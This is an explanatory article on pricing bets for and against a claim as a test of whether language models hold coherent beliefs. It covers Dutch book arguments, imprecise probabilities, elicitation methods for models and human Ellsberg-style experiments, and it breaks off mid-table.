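# Pricing both sides of a question as a test of coherent AI beliefs

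## What does it mean to price both sides of a question?

Pricing both sides of a question tests whether an agent's judgments about an uncertain claim are consistent. A researcher asks the agent what a bet on the claim is worth and, separately, what a bet against it is worth. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so under certain conditions the two values should add up to the value of a sure payment. Psychologists and economists have long used bets to measure how likely people think events are. Researchers now ask similar questions of large language models, AI systems that generate text and increasingly make decisions under uncertainty.

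Take the claim that more than 50 millimetres of rain will fall at the De Bilt weather station in the Netherlands in March 2027, and call it A. A researcher opens four separate conversations with the same model. In the first she asks for the probability of A, and in the second for the probability of not-A, that 50 millimetres or less will fall. In the third she describes a ticket that pays 1 dollar if A is true and nothing otherwise, and asks for the most the model would pay for it. The fourth conversation repeats this for a ticket on not-A. Suppose she gets these answers (the numbers are invented):

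| | A | not-A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Price of a ticket | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

The model's stated probabilities add up to 1, but it would pay only 88 cents in total for the two tickets if it bought them one at a time, even though together they are certain to pay a dollar. From the first row alone, the researcher would conclude that the model has a single degree of belief of 0.60, but the second row gives her reason to doubt that.

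A claim is a statement that will turn out true or false, and its negation is true exactly when the claim is false. A ticket on a claim A pays 1 unit if A is true and nothing otherwise, while a ticket on its negation, not-A, pays 1 unit if A is false and nothing otherwise. Additivity requires the values for A and not-A to sum to the value of a sure payment, which is 1 for probabilities. It follows from a broader rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* that if two claims cannot both be true, the strength of belief that one or the other is true equals the sum of the strengths of belief in each. A and not-A cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so their strengths must sum to 1.

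An agent can have two prices for the same ticket. The buying price is the most it would pay, and the selling price is the least it would accept to issue the ticket or give it up. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at a given price would gladly sell at it, so the two prices become one fair price. On that basis, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* defines a degree of belief as the price at which you would buy or sell a ticket. A clever trader can then make a guaranteed profit from anyone whose fair prices for the two sides don't add up to 1. But the same entry notes that an agent may have no such single price. The invented 0.55 and 0.33 are buying prices, which can total less than 1 without any confusion about rain if the agent's selling prices are higher.

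Elicitation is the procedure a researcher uses to obtain a probability, price or choice, and the wording of the request matters. *Artificial Finance* (2025) surveyed a range of language models, asking in some items for the most the model would pay to play a lottery and in others for the most it would pay to avoid one. Both answers are amounts of money, but only the first is a buying price for the lottery.

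### Exact complements

The two probabilities must add up to 1 only if the second claim is the exact complement of the first. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), an early set of such tests, pairs the question of whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035 with the question of whether half or less will be. Exactly one of the two answers must be yes.

It is easy to write a negation that isn't the exact opposite of the original claim. Suppose A is "the home team wins" and the researcher uses "the away team wins" as its opposite. A sensible forecaster might give these probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30 and keep 0.25 for a draw. The sum is only 0.75 because the researcher's question leaves out the draw. A sum above 1, such as 1.20, would still be incoherent, since the teams cannot both win. The probabilities of overlapping claims, such as "more than 50 millimetres"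 and "less than 60 millimetres", should sum to more than 1.

Betting exchanges have to decide in advance what happens when neither side wins. Under Polymarket's *Sports Contract Rules*, sports in which draws are common get three separate contracts, one for each team and one for the draw. Other sports get a two-sided contract, and each side pays 50 cents if a game ends in an unexpected tie or the organisers cancel it permanently. This rule makes the values of the two sides sum to 1, but neither value is the probability of a win. For example, if one team has a 0.55 chance of winning, the other 0.43, and a tie 0.02, the two sides are worth 0.56 and 0.44, because each includes half the probability of a tie.

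A precisely worded yes-or-no question can still resolve to neither answer. The forecasting site Metaculus annulled *Before 2024, will Iran possess enough fissile material to make a warhead?*, so neither answer counted as correct. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes traders who bet on whether the company would launch its US platform by the end of the year, then disagreed over whether opening it to a small group of testers counted. A model that allows for such outcomes may give the two sides probabilities that sum to 0.97, and may be right to. Researchers can reduce the problem by spelling out how each question will resolve and checking that the two sets of criteria match. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used a language model for this check and discarded pairs in which the second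 question's criteria did not negate the first's.

### How researchers question a model

A language model can usually use only its training and the text in front of it, so if a researcher starts a new conversation for each question, the model answers the second without access to its answer to the first. This is impossible with people, and asking them for a belief can affect what they do next. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this effect by eliciting a model's beliefs and its decisions in separate contexts.

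In a shared conversation, the model can see that it has already answered 0.60 and subtract it from 1. The two answers then sum correctly, but the researcher learns little about whether two separate judgments agree. Earlier answers also influence later ones in a subtler way. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) isolates this effect by writing either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's own first answer and then asking a second question about the same subject. The two versions differ in a single token (the unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model processes), and that token affects the next answer. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) looks at whole conversations and estimates that 44.7% of answers differ materially from the answers to the same final message sent alone. The answers given in context were also better on average, so the earlier turns were not just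 interference.

Some systems are less sensitive. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Putting ten related questions into one request changed its answers no more than sending the same request twice did. For a model that writes text, asking each question in a separate conversation is still the stricter design, because the model can't copy its earlier answers.

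Researchers also have to choose which probability to use. A stated probability is the number a model gives when asked how likely a claim is. A token probability is the probability the model assigns to a possible next token, such as "yes", as it generates text, and researchers can read it if they have access to those values. The two can differ. A model that would state 0.60 for rain might put 0.95 on "yes" if it has to give a one-word answer, because "yes" is the better single guess. With token probabilities, the test has to compare "yes" to the question about A with "yes" to the question about not-A. Finding that "yes" and "no" to one question sum to about 1 doesn't show that the model's beliefs are coherent, because its probabilities for all possible next tokens always sum to 1.

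Choosing between token probabilities and stated probabilities can reverse the result. Li and colleagues measured both in one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 480 pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. The token probabilities of "yes" summed to about 0.74 on average, and the stated probabilities to about 1.05. The model therefore looks too reluctant to affirm either side by the first measure and slightly too willing by the second. Researchers have not settled which measure of confidence is better in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews comparisons that reach different conclusions and finds that the better-performing measure can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same.

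Chance also affects the answers. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how far the choice strays from the most likely token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes this deliberate randomness from unintended fluctuation in the underlying scores, which often differ between identical requests, partly because the hardware processes each request alongside those of other users. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the unintended fluctuation is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where many interesting forecasts lie.

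Random variation alone can make a coherent model fail the test. Suppose each price varies independently around a stable value with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sum of the two prices then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. If the variation follows a bell curve, the sum will miss 1 by about 0.056 on average, even when the stable values add up to exactly 1. The shortfall of 0.12 in the invented example is 1.7 standard deviations, which suggests incoherence but doesn't establish it. If the researcher averages five answers to each price question, the standard deviation of the sum drops to about 0.03, and chance alone would very rarely produce the same shortfall.

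Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, average five samples to get a model's belief and calculate a noise floor, the error that sampling alone would produce. They measure the noise because users of commercial models often cannot see the temperature or set it to zero. Li and colleagues repeated every question to Jev and estimated its noise floor at 0.013, so sampling alone could explain a gap of that size between its two answers.

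The money is usually imaginary. Experimenters can pay people according to their answers because they can safely assume that people prefer more money to less. Yamin, Tang and colleagues think any such assumption is hard to justify for a language model, and that credible incentives are difficult to create in a simulation. Pretend stakes can still indicate how likely a model is to be right. In Todasco (2025), *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, models bet an invented currency on whether other models had answered maths and logic questions correctly. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for bets under 1,000 coins. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a rare exception, used real money, giving six models live accounts of $10,000 each on the exchange Kalshi. It remains unclear, though, whether a loss matters to a model in the way it matters to a human trader.

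### Stated probabilities, converted prices and a model's own prices

Much of the research on language models studies the probabilities a model states. The researcher asks for the probability of a claim and of its negation, without mentioning a bet, and adds the two numbers. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) runs this kind of test, explicitly using the number the model generates rather than a token probability. A good result shows that the model's reports agree with each other, which is the top row of the table above.

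Other studies use the language of markets without asking the model to trade. Paleka and colleagues treat a model's stated probabilities as prices offered by a market maker (a dealer who quotes prices to all comers) and calculate the profit a trader could guarantee. This puts errors on a common scale. For example, 0.50 and 0.60 sum to 1.10, while 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.90. Both pairs miss 1 by 0.10, but under their formula the second costs the market maker more than five times as much, because moving a price near 0 or 1 counts for more. The conversion adds no evidence about what the model would pay. In the invented example, this method would use the stated probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, so it would find no guaranteed profit and would not reveal the 88 cents.

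A model can also set prices or make choices itself, and only this evidence bears directly on the bottom row. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, four models named selling prices for gambles and, in separate calls, chose between them. They often chose the gamble with the better chance of a modest prize but put a higher price on the riskier one. The prompts stated all the odds, so the models did not have to estimate them, yet their choices and prices conflicted. A price can therefore be distorted by something other than how likely the model thinks a claim is.

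A single choice reveals less than a price. A model that accepts a ticket on A at 33 cents shows only that its buying price is at least 33 cents. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, address this by presenting the same case to a model in 16 ways, including direct questions about probability, practical decisions and bets with stated payoffs. They match the terms so that an agent maximising its expected payoff would make the same choice whether it was offered a bet at 2 to 1 or told to act above a probability of one third. A model that states a probability of 0.60 but turns down the bet has given inconsistent answers, and researchers can count how often this happens.

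### Coherence is not accuracy

A set of judgments is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, and accurate if it matches what happens. Suppose only 20 millimetres of rain falls at De Bilt, so A is false. A forecaster who gave A 0.90 and not-A 0.10 was coherent but badly wrong. A second forecaster, who gave 0.15 and 0.80, was incoherent because the two numbers add up to 0.95 instead of 1, but that forecast would have been far more useful to a farmer. Coherence also puts no limit on how strange a belief can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on probability gives the example of someone who is certain that a particular sentence rules the universe, yet breaks none of the rules.

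Calibration, a common measure of forecasting quality, averages over many cases, so it can hide conflicts within a single case. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance come true. Li and colleagues imagine a system that judges whether the evidence supports a claim, and that gives 0.7 to "yes" and 0.6 to "no". If errors on other claims offset these, the system may still look well calibrated, even though its decision on this claim depends on how the question was phrased.

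A test of additivity detects that conflict without waiting for any outcome, so a researcher can run it today on a question about the Senate in 2035. But because the test doesn't use outcomes, it doesn't measure knowledge. A model that states 0.50 for every claim and pays 50 cents for every ticket will always pass.

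## When must the two prices add up to one, and when may they not?

The usual argument that the two prices must add up to 1 is that a trader can make a guaranteed profit when they don't. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti arrived at it independently in the late 1920s. Ramsey mentioned it only in passing, in a paper he wrote in 1926. De Finetti was the first to publish it, in 1930, as the philosopher Donald Gillies explains in *The subjective theory*.

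### The guaranteed loss

Gillies imagines a psychologist who wants to measure how strongly a man believes a claim. The man must name a price for a ticket on it before he learns whether he will be buying or selling. He would gain by naming a low price if he knew he was going to buy, and a high one if he knew he was going to sell. Since he doesn't know, he does best to name the price he thinks fair. The psychologist then chooses the side and the number of tickets, and the man has to trade. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni describe the same arrangement in *Zero-probability and coherent betting*, with a bookmaker who must accept any number of bets, on either side, at the odds he has published.

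A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose an agent prices a ticket that pays 1 if A is true at 0.62, and a ticket that pays 1 if A is false at 0.48. A trader sells it both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.10. If the agent instead prices the tickets at 0.55 and 0.33, the trader buys both from it for 0.88. The agent then pays out 1 and loses 0.12.

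| | Ticket on A | Ticket on not-A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys at 0.62 and 0.48, A is true | +0.38 | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| Agent buys at 0.62 and 0.48, A is false | −0.62 | +0.52 | −0.10 |
| Agent sells at 0.55 and 0.33, A is true | −0.45 | +0.33 | −0.12 |
| Agent sells at 0.55 and 0.33, A is false | +0.55 | −0.67 | −0.12 |

The same method works for any prices p and q that don't sum to 1. If p + q is greater than 1, the trader sells both tickets and gains p + q − 1. If p + q is less than 1, the trader buys both and gains 1 − p − q. Trading more tickets multiplies the profit, so even a tiny discrepancy can lead to a large loss for whoever set the prices.

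If an agent's prices are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, it can't be made to lose either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Kemeny and Lehman with independent proofs of the general result in 1955. The proof for a claim and its negation is short. Suppose the agent buys s tickets on A at price p and t tickets on not-A at price 1 − p, where a negative number means that it sells. If A is true, it gains (s − t)(1 − p). If A is false, it gains −(s − t)p. These can't both be negative, so no choice of s and t guarantees a loss. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points to a quicker proof using expectations. The two gains, weighted by p and 1 − p, average zero, so they can't both be losses.

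The prices must also lie between 0 and 1. Prices of 1.20 and −0.20 add up to 1, but anyone who pays 1.20 for the ticket on A will lose at least 0.20. When both prices are in this range, adding them is enough to check for a sure loss, but larger sets of related claims require a linear program.

### Buying prices and selling prices

The argument requires that the trader can choose whether the agent buys or sells. Gillies himself notes that stock market dealers instead quote one price for buying and another for selling. If 0.55 and 0.33 are only the most an agent would pay for the two tickets, nobody can make it sell at those prices. The trader can sell it both tickets, but the agent then pays 0.88 for a certain 1 and gains 0.12. Likewise, an agent that would sell the two tickets for no less than 0.67 and 0.45 collects at least 1.12 for both and pays out 1, so it gains at least 0.12.

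Buying prices therefore expose the agent to a sure loss only if they sum to more than 1, and selling prices only if they sum to less than 1. The agent must also not sell a ticket for less than it would pay for the same ticket, since a trader could then buy the ticket at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one.

The figures 0.67 and 0.45 follow from the buying prices. Issuing a ticket on A for 0.67 is the same bet as buying a ticket on not-A for 0.33, because in both cases the agent loses 0.33 if A is true and gains 0.67 if A is false. So if an agent cares only about what it gains or loses, its lowest price for issuing a ticket on A and its highest price for buying one on not-A must sum to 1. *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?* (Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk, 2026) proves a general version of this rule that holds even for agents that cannot rank every pair of options.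 The rule applies to tickets the agent issues, not tickets it already owns, because people may value a thing differently once they have it.

The shortfall in the two buying prices (1 − 0.88 = 0.12) therefore equals the gap between the issuing and buying prices for A (0.67 − 0.55 = 0.12). The rule also gives researchers a stricter test than adding the two buying prices. Suppose a model would pay at most 0.33 for a ticket on not-A but would issue a ticket on A for 0.60. Issuing that ticket amounts to paying 0.40 for not-A, which is above the model's limit of 0.33. The model has valued the same bet in two ways, although no trader can guarantee a profit from the discrepancy.

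### Can a gap between the prices be rational?

The statistician Cedric Smith dropped de Finetti's requirement of a single price in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a full theory without it in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Walley calls the buying price of a ticket its lower prevision and the selling price its upper prevision. The agent may decline to trade at prices between the two. De Finetti's fair price is the special case in which the buying and selling prices are equal.

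Such a gap makes sense when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. If the agent can conclude only that the chance of heavy rain lies between 0.55 and 0.67, a ticket on A is worth at least 0.55 and a ticket on not-A at least 0.33. Those values are its lower previsions, and they sum to 0.88 without any error in its reasoning. Walley's theory still rules out lower previsions that sum to more than 1, since an agent that bought both tickets at those prices would be certain to lose money.

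De Finetti was not persuaded, and in 1962 he and the statistician Leonard Savage published an example of what the gap costs, which Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) retell in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*. A vendor offers 100 tickets on A, each paying 100 euros if A is true, at prices of 1 euro, 2 euros and so on up to 100, and another 100 tickets on not-A at the same prices. An agent with a single probability of 0.63 for A buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest on not-A. It spends 2,719 euros, and gains 3,581 if A is true and 981 if A is false. An agent with lower and upper probabilities of 0.53 and 0.73 buys only 53 and 27 tickets, and gains 3,491 or 891. It is 90 euros worse off in both cases, because the 20 tickets it passed over, 10 on each side, cost 910 euros in total and would have paid 1,000 whether A was true or false.

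Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that the example depends on a poor decision rule, which rejects any ticket that isn't attractive on its own. An agent with a range of probabilities can compare combinations of tickets, and would never choose one that pays less than another in every case. This reply applies less well to a language model that prices each ticket in a separate conversation. Such a model can't compare combinations, so it would miss the 90 euros even if its cautious price for each ticket were reasonable.

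The two sides also disagree about what a range represents. De Finetti and Savage compared it to what someone can calculate about a triangle's area from only its longest and shortest sides. The calculation gives limits, but the triangle still has one exact area. On their view, an agent that reflected carefully enough would settle on one price, and a range shows only that the agent or the researcher has not finished working it out. If they are right, more careful questioning should narrow the gap between a model's prices. On Walley's view, the gap may remain because the evidence may not support a more exact price.

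An agent may refuse to trade in the gap because it is sure it prefers not to bet, or because it cannot decide and declines out of caution. Lewandowski and colleagues offer a way to tell which by adding two prices, the lowest at which the agent is confident it would rather not buy and the highest at which it is confident it would rather not issue. Suppose the ticket on A has a buying price of 0.55 and an issuing price of 0.67, and the two added prices are 0.59 and 0.63. Then the agent definitely prefers not to bet between 0.59 and 0.63, which is 0.04 of the 0.12 gap. The remaining 0.08 reflects indecision, half of it about buying (0.55 to 0.59) and half about issuing (0.63 to 0.67).

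### What a sure payment is worth

The two prices must add up to the value of a sure payment, which is sometimes less than the amount printed on the ticket. One reason is delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Darrell Rowbottom's observation that the buyer of a bet pays now and may collect later, while the seller collects now and may pay later. If money grows at 5% a year, a certain dollar in a year is worth about 95 cents today. An agent with beliefs of 0.60 and 0.40 should then pay about 57 and 38 cents for tickets that pay in a year. These prices correctly add up to 95 cents, but a researcher who expected a dollar would wrongly report a shortfall.

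The two prices may also not add up to one because the bet may never pay. Flaminio and colleagues consider claims whose truth nobody will ever be able to establish. Someone who bought a ticket on such a claim would get nothing back, so the only coherent price is 0. Nobody can settle the negation either, so its price is also 0. The two prices then sum to 0, although one of the two claims is true.

### Risk aversion and matching probabilities

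An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists usually describe this with a utility function, which measures how much the agent values each amount of money. For a risk-averse agent, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

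Suppose an agent owns nothing, has a utility equal to the square root of its money, and gives A a probability of 0.5. A ticket that pays 100 if A is true has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. A sure payment of 25 also has a utility of 5, so the agent values the ticket at 25. It values the ticket on not-A at 25 as well. The two values sum to 50, half of the 100 that the pair is certain to pay, even though the agent's beliefs are coherent.

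The distortion depends on the size of the prize compared with what the agent already has. If the same agent starts with 10,000, each ticket is worth 49.94 to it and the sum is 99.88. De Finetti therefore kept the stakes small. Ramsey objected that people can't be bothered with trifles, which also makes the measurement less accurate. Gillies thinks an experimenter can usually find a stake small enough not to hurt the person but large enough to make them think. He notes that a stake of £500 would be absurd for someone with savings of £500 but not for a billionaire. It is harder to say what counts as a small stake for a language model, which has no savings unless the prompt describes some.

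Matching probabilities remove the distortion without any need to know the agent's wealth or utility function. The researcher offers a choice between a ticket on A that pays 100 and a lottery that pays 100 with a known chance r, and looks for the r at which the agent is indifferent. If the agent believes A to degree p and u is its utility function, indifference means that

p·u(100) + (1 − p)·u(0) = r·u(100) + (1 − r)·u(0).

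This simplifies to (p − r)(u(100) − u(0)) = 0. Since the agent prefers 100 to nothing, r must equal p. The shape of the utility function doesn't matter, because the same two outcomes, 100 and nothing, appear on both sides. The agent that valued each ticket at 25 has matching probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for not-A, which sum to 1.

A researcher can find r through a series of choices instead of asking for it directly. She can start with a lottery at 0.50, move to 0.75 or 0.25 depending on the agent's choice, and keep halving the range. Seven choices locate r to within one percentage point. The method assumes that the agent cares only about its chance of winning, so it would not remove the effect of ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones.

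### Prices that add up but are not beliefs

Prices can also pass the test and still misstate what the agent believes. Suppose that heavy rain would flood an agent's house and leave it short of money, so that an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to it if A were true. It believes A to degree 0.5. At a price x, a small ticket on A gains it 1 − x if it rains heavily, when money counts double, and costs it x otherwise. The price is fair when

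0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) = 0.5 × 1 × x,

which gives x = 2/3, or about 0.67. The same calculation for not-A gives 1/3, or about 0.33. The prices sum to 1 and no trader can make a sure profit from them, but neither equals the agent's belief of 0.5. An agent that believed A to degree 2/3 and valued money equally in all weather would name identical prices.

Smaller stakes don't help, because even a cent is worth twice as much in a flood. Matching probabilities doesn't help either. The ticket pays only when money is worth twice as much, whereas the lottery prize may arrive in either kind of weather, so it is worth 1.5 times the ordinary amount on average. The agent is indifferent when 0.5 × 2 = r × 1.5, so r is again 2/3. This happens because the claim's truth changes the value of the money. Merely hoping for rain would not have this effect, because an agent that enjoys rain will enjoy it with or without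 the ticket, so its enjoyment cancels out of the comparison.

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988) that an expert's other stakes in an event can alter the probabilities a researcher obtains. Researchers can guard against this by asking about claims whose truth doesn't affect how much the agent values the prize. For a language model, claims about rainfall at De Bilt are probably safe, but a claim that its developer will go bankrupt is less so, at least if the prompt has given the model a role in the company.

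### Are two tickets worth the sum of their separate prices?

Even for an agent with no stake in the claim, the Dutch book argument needs a further assumption, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the package principle. Under this principle, if an agent ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, it ought to pay X + Y for both together. Without it, an agent could value a ticket on A at 0.62 and a ticket on not-A at 0.48, but value the pair at 1. After buying one ticket at full price, it would refuse to pay full price for the other.

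The philosopher Frederic Schick raised this objection in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), and everyday cases support it. Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) describes someone with 2 dollars who needs 1 dollar for the bus but would rather take a 6-dollar cab. He would bet a dollar on a die showing 6 if winning would get him the cab fare, and he would just as willingly bet it on a 5. He won't take both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk home.

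A claim and its negation differ from the cab case because one of the tickets on A and not-A is certain to win, whereas bets on a 5 and a 6 can both lose. Fear of a double loss therefore can't explain why an agent that considers the two tickets separately would value them at more than 1 in total, though a taste for risk could. A total below 1 is easier to explain, since each ticket removes the risk in the other. The square-root agent, for example, values each ticket at 25 on its own and the pair at 100.

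That agent is also harder to exploit than its separate prices suggest. Suppose it owns both tickets and a trader offers to buy the one on A. Selling it would turn a certain 100 into a gamble, so the agent now asks for 56.25. It will then sell the other ticket for 43.75, which leaves it with exactly 100. A trader could buy the two tickets for 25 each only from an agent that did not know about its other ticket. A person can hardly be in that position, but a language model that answers in separate conversations is in it by design.

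Critics also doubt that the threat of a loss proves anything about beliefs. An agent can avoid the loss by refusing to bet. And a trader who can guarantee himself a profit from bad prices could instead take the other side and give the agent a sure gain, for instance by buying the two tickets priced at 0.62 and 0.48 for 1.10. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He answers that an agent should accept both fair and better-than-fair bets. A coherent agent can then make the same sure gains from a careless trader, but only an incoherent agent is exposed to sure losses.

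Armendt answers that the trader is only a dramatic illustration of a fault that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. He finds this reading in Ramsey, who complained that such an agent's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". A ticket on A plus a ticket on not-A is a sure payment of 1 under another description. Armendt uses the term "divided-mind inconsistency" for giving one thing two different values at the same time.

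This answer covers only part of what the argument needs, as Armendt recognises. The full requirement is a chain of two equalities:

value of A ticket + value of not-A ticket = value of the pair = value of a sure 1.

Consistency requires the second equality, because the pair of tickets and the sure payment are the same thing, but it doesn't require the first, which is the package principle. Armendt proposes measuring payoffs in units of value instead of money. This works for the square-root agent, whose two tickets each have an expected utility of 5, which add up to the utility of 10 it gets from a sure 100. But he concedes that a determined critic can object again. The theories for measuring value in such units start from assumptions about rational preference, and economists and philosophers may have chosen some of those assumptions because they make values add up.

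The argument starts by assuming that an agent with a belief of p in A regards p as the fair price of the ticket, and this gap is more awkward for a researcher who wants to learn about beliefs. The usual justification is that the expected gain at that price is zero when winning has weight p and losing has weight 1 − p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden has pointed out that this already assumes the agent's belief in not-A is 1 − p, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

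Suppose instead that an agent believes A to degree 0.62 and not-A to degree 0.48, and uses both numbers unadjusted. For the ticket on A, it sets the price x so that 0.62 × (1 − x) = 0.48 × x, which gives 0.62 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.56. For the ticket on not-A, it gets 0.48 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.44. These prices sum to 1 and no trader can exploit them, although the underlying beliefs sum to 1.10. The agent would pass a test of its prices but fail a test of its stated probabilities, the reverse of what happens in the invented rainfall example.

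## What do people do when they price both sides?

People often give probabilities for a claim and its negation that add up to 1, but then bet as if the probabilities didn't. The economist Daniel Ellsberg drew attention to this in 1961 with two thought experiments, which researchers have since run many times with real participants.

### Ellsberg's urns

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, describe the simpler of the two. One box holds 50 red balls and 50 green balls. Another holds 100 balls, all red or green, in unknown proportion. You guess a colour, draw a ball from one of the boxes without looking, and win $20 if you guessed right. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but would rather draw from the 50/50 box. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, cite a survey of 39 such experiments in which slightly more than half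 of participants, on average, showed this preference.

No single probability fits these choices. Let r be the probability of drawing red from the unknown box. Someone who prefers the 50/50 box when betting on red must think r is less than 0.5. If they also prefer it when betting on green, they must think 1 − r is less than 0.5, so r is more than 0.5. Their matching probabilities (the known chances they would accept in exchange for each bet) might be 0.45 for each color. These add up to 0.90, even though the ball is certain to be red or green.

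Ellsberg's other case uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black is less likely than red. But they would also rather bet against red than against black, which suggests the opposite. They avoid betting either for or against black, whose odds they don't know.

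Ellsberg called many of these people reasonable and wrote that "they insist that they want to behave this way" (quoted in Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005, *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*). In work from 1974, 80% of people still preferred the known odds after researchers had told them about the paradox (cited in Chen, 2024, *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*).

### Betting on what you know

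If people dislike vague odds in themselves, they should prefer a lottery with known odds to a bet on their own judgment whenever they think the two are equally likely to win. Heath and Tversky tested this with 55 students, who answered four-choice general-knowledge questions and stated their confidence in each answer. The students then chose between betting on their answer and playing a lottery with a chance of winning equal to their stated confidence. For example, a student who was 75% confident could bet on being right or draw from a bag in which 75 of 100 numbered chips won.

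The students avoided betting on their own answers only when they were unsure of them. Those who played for money bet on their answer 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or less, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or more. The figures for unpaid students were 22% and 69%.

Confidence and knowledge usually go together, so Heath and Tversky also looked for cases where people had one without the other. They asked 108 students about long shots, such as which film would win the next Oscar for best picture. When students gave their own guess less than an even chance, they still bet on it 61% of the time if they felt they knew the field, but only 36% of the time if they didn't. In another experiment, 23 students who knew about politics or football, but not both, ranked bets with equal stated probabilities. They put their strong subject first, the lottery next and their weak subject last.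 This preference lowered their chance of winning, since bets on the strong subject would have won 60% of the time and the lottery 69%.

Heath and Tversky explain the pattern by credit and blame. Experts get credit for winning and can call a loss an upset, while novices look lucky when they win and ignorant when they lose. The same reasoning could explain why 67% of 184 people would rather bet on whether a randomly chosen share would rise or fall tomorrow than on which way it had moved yesterday, which they didn't know but somebody else did.

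In all these cases, people bet only on their own best guess. A source preference, a liking for one kind of uncertainty over another, has to appear on both sides of a claim. On half the general-knowledge questions, the students instead chose between betting that their answer was wrong and playing a lottery with a matching chance of winning. They took the bet only 40.5% of the time, and their confidence made no systematic difference. Their liking for bets on what they knew did not extend to betting against their own answers. Heath and Tversky note that students may also have avoided the bet because "one of the other three answers" is more complicated to bet on than a single answer.

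Their last experiment addressed this by having people price both sides directly. Sixty-eight Stanford students said what tickets paying $15 were worth to them. Some tickets concerned familiar subjects, such as whether the air distance between New York and San Francisco is more than 2,500 miles. Others concerned unfamiliar ones, such as whether Beijing is more than 3,000 miles from Bangkok. Different students priced the opposite sides of each question.

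| | Average price of a ticket | Total for both sides | Share of the $15 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects | $7.12 | $14.24 | 95% |
| Coin toss | $7.00 | $14.00 | 93% |
| Unfamiliar subjects | $5.96 | $11.92 | 79% |

The students paid nearly 20% more for tickets on familiar subjects. If their beliefs are additive, a student who finds one side more likely must find the other less likely, so higher beliefs can't explain the difference. The median price was $7.50 for the claim that more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates receive housing on campus, and $10 for its negation. For a claim about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the median prices were $3 and $7. Anyone willing to pay both Stanford prices would spend $17.50 to win $15. But different groups priced the two sides, so no student is known to have held both prices.

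Heath and Tversky told students that a few of them would play whichever of two bets they had priced higher. That gave the students a reason to rank the bets honestly, but not to state exact amounts, so the gap between subjects is more trustworthy than the totals.

### Seeing one subject or two

In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) propose the comparative ignorance hypothesis, that people mark down an unfamiliar bet only when a more familiar one reminds them how little they know. In one study, they asked people to price bets that a future temperature would be above or below a given value, in a familiar city and an unfamiliar one with a similar climate. People who saw both cities priced bets on the familiar city higher, on both sides. When each person saw only one city, the difference seemed to disappear.

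A simpler version, which Arlo-Costa and Helzner summarise, used two bags of 100 red and black poker chips. One bag had 50 of each colour, and the other had an unknown mixture. Fox and Tversky asked 141 Stanford students to state the most they would pay for a ticket that paid $100 if they won. Some priced a ticket for each bag, while others saw only one bag.

| | 50/50 bag | Unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
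| Students who priced both bags | $24.34 | $14.85 |
| Students who priced one bag | $17.94 | $18.42 |

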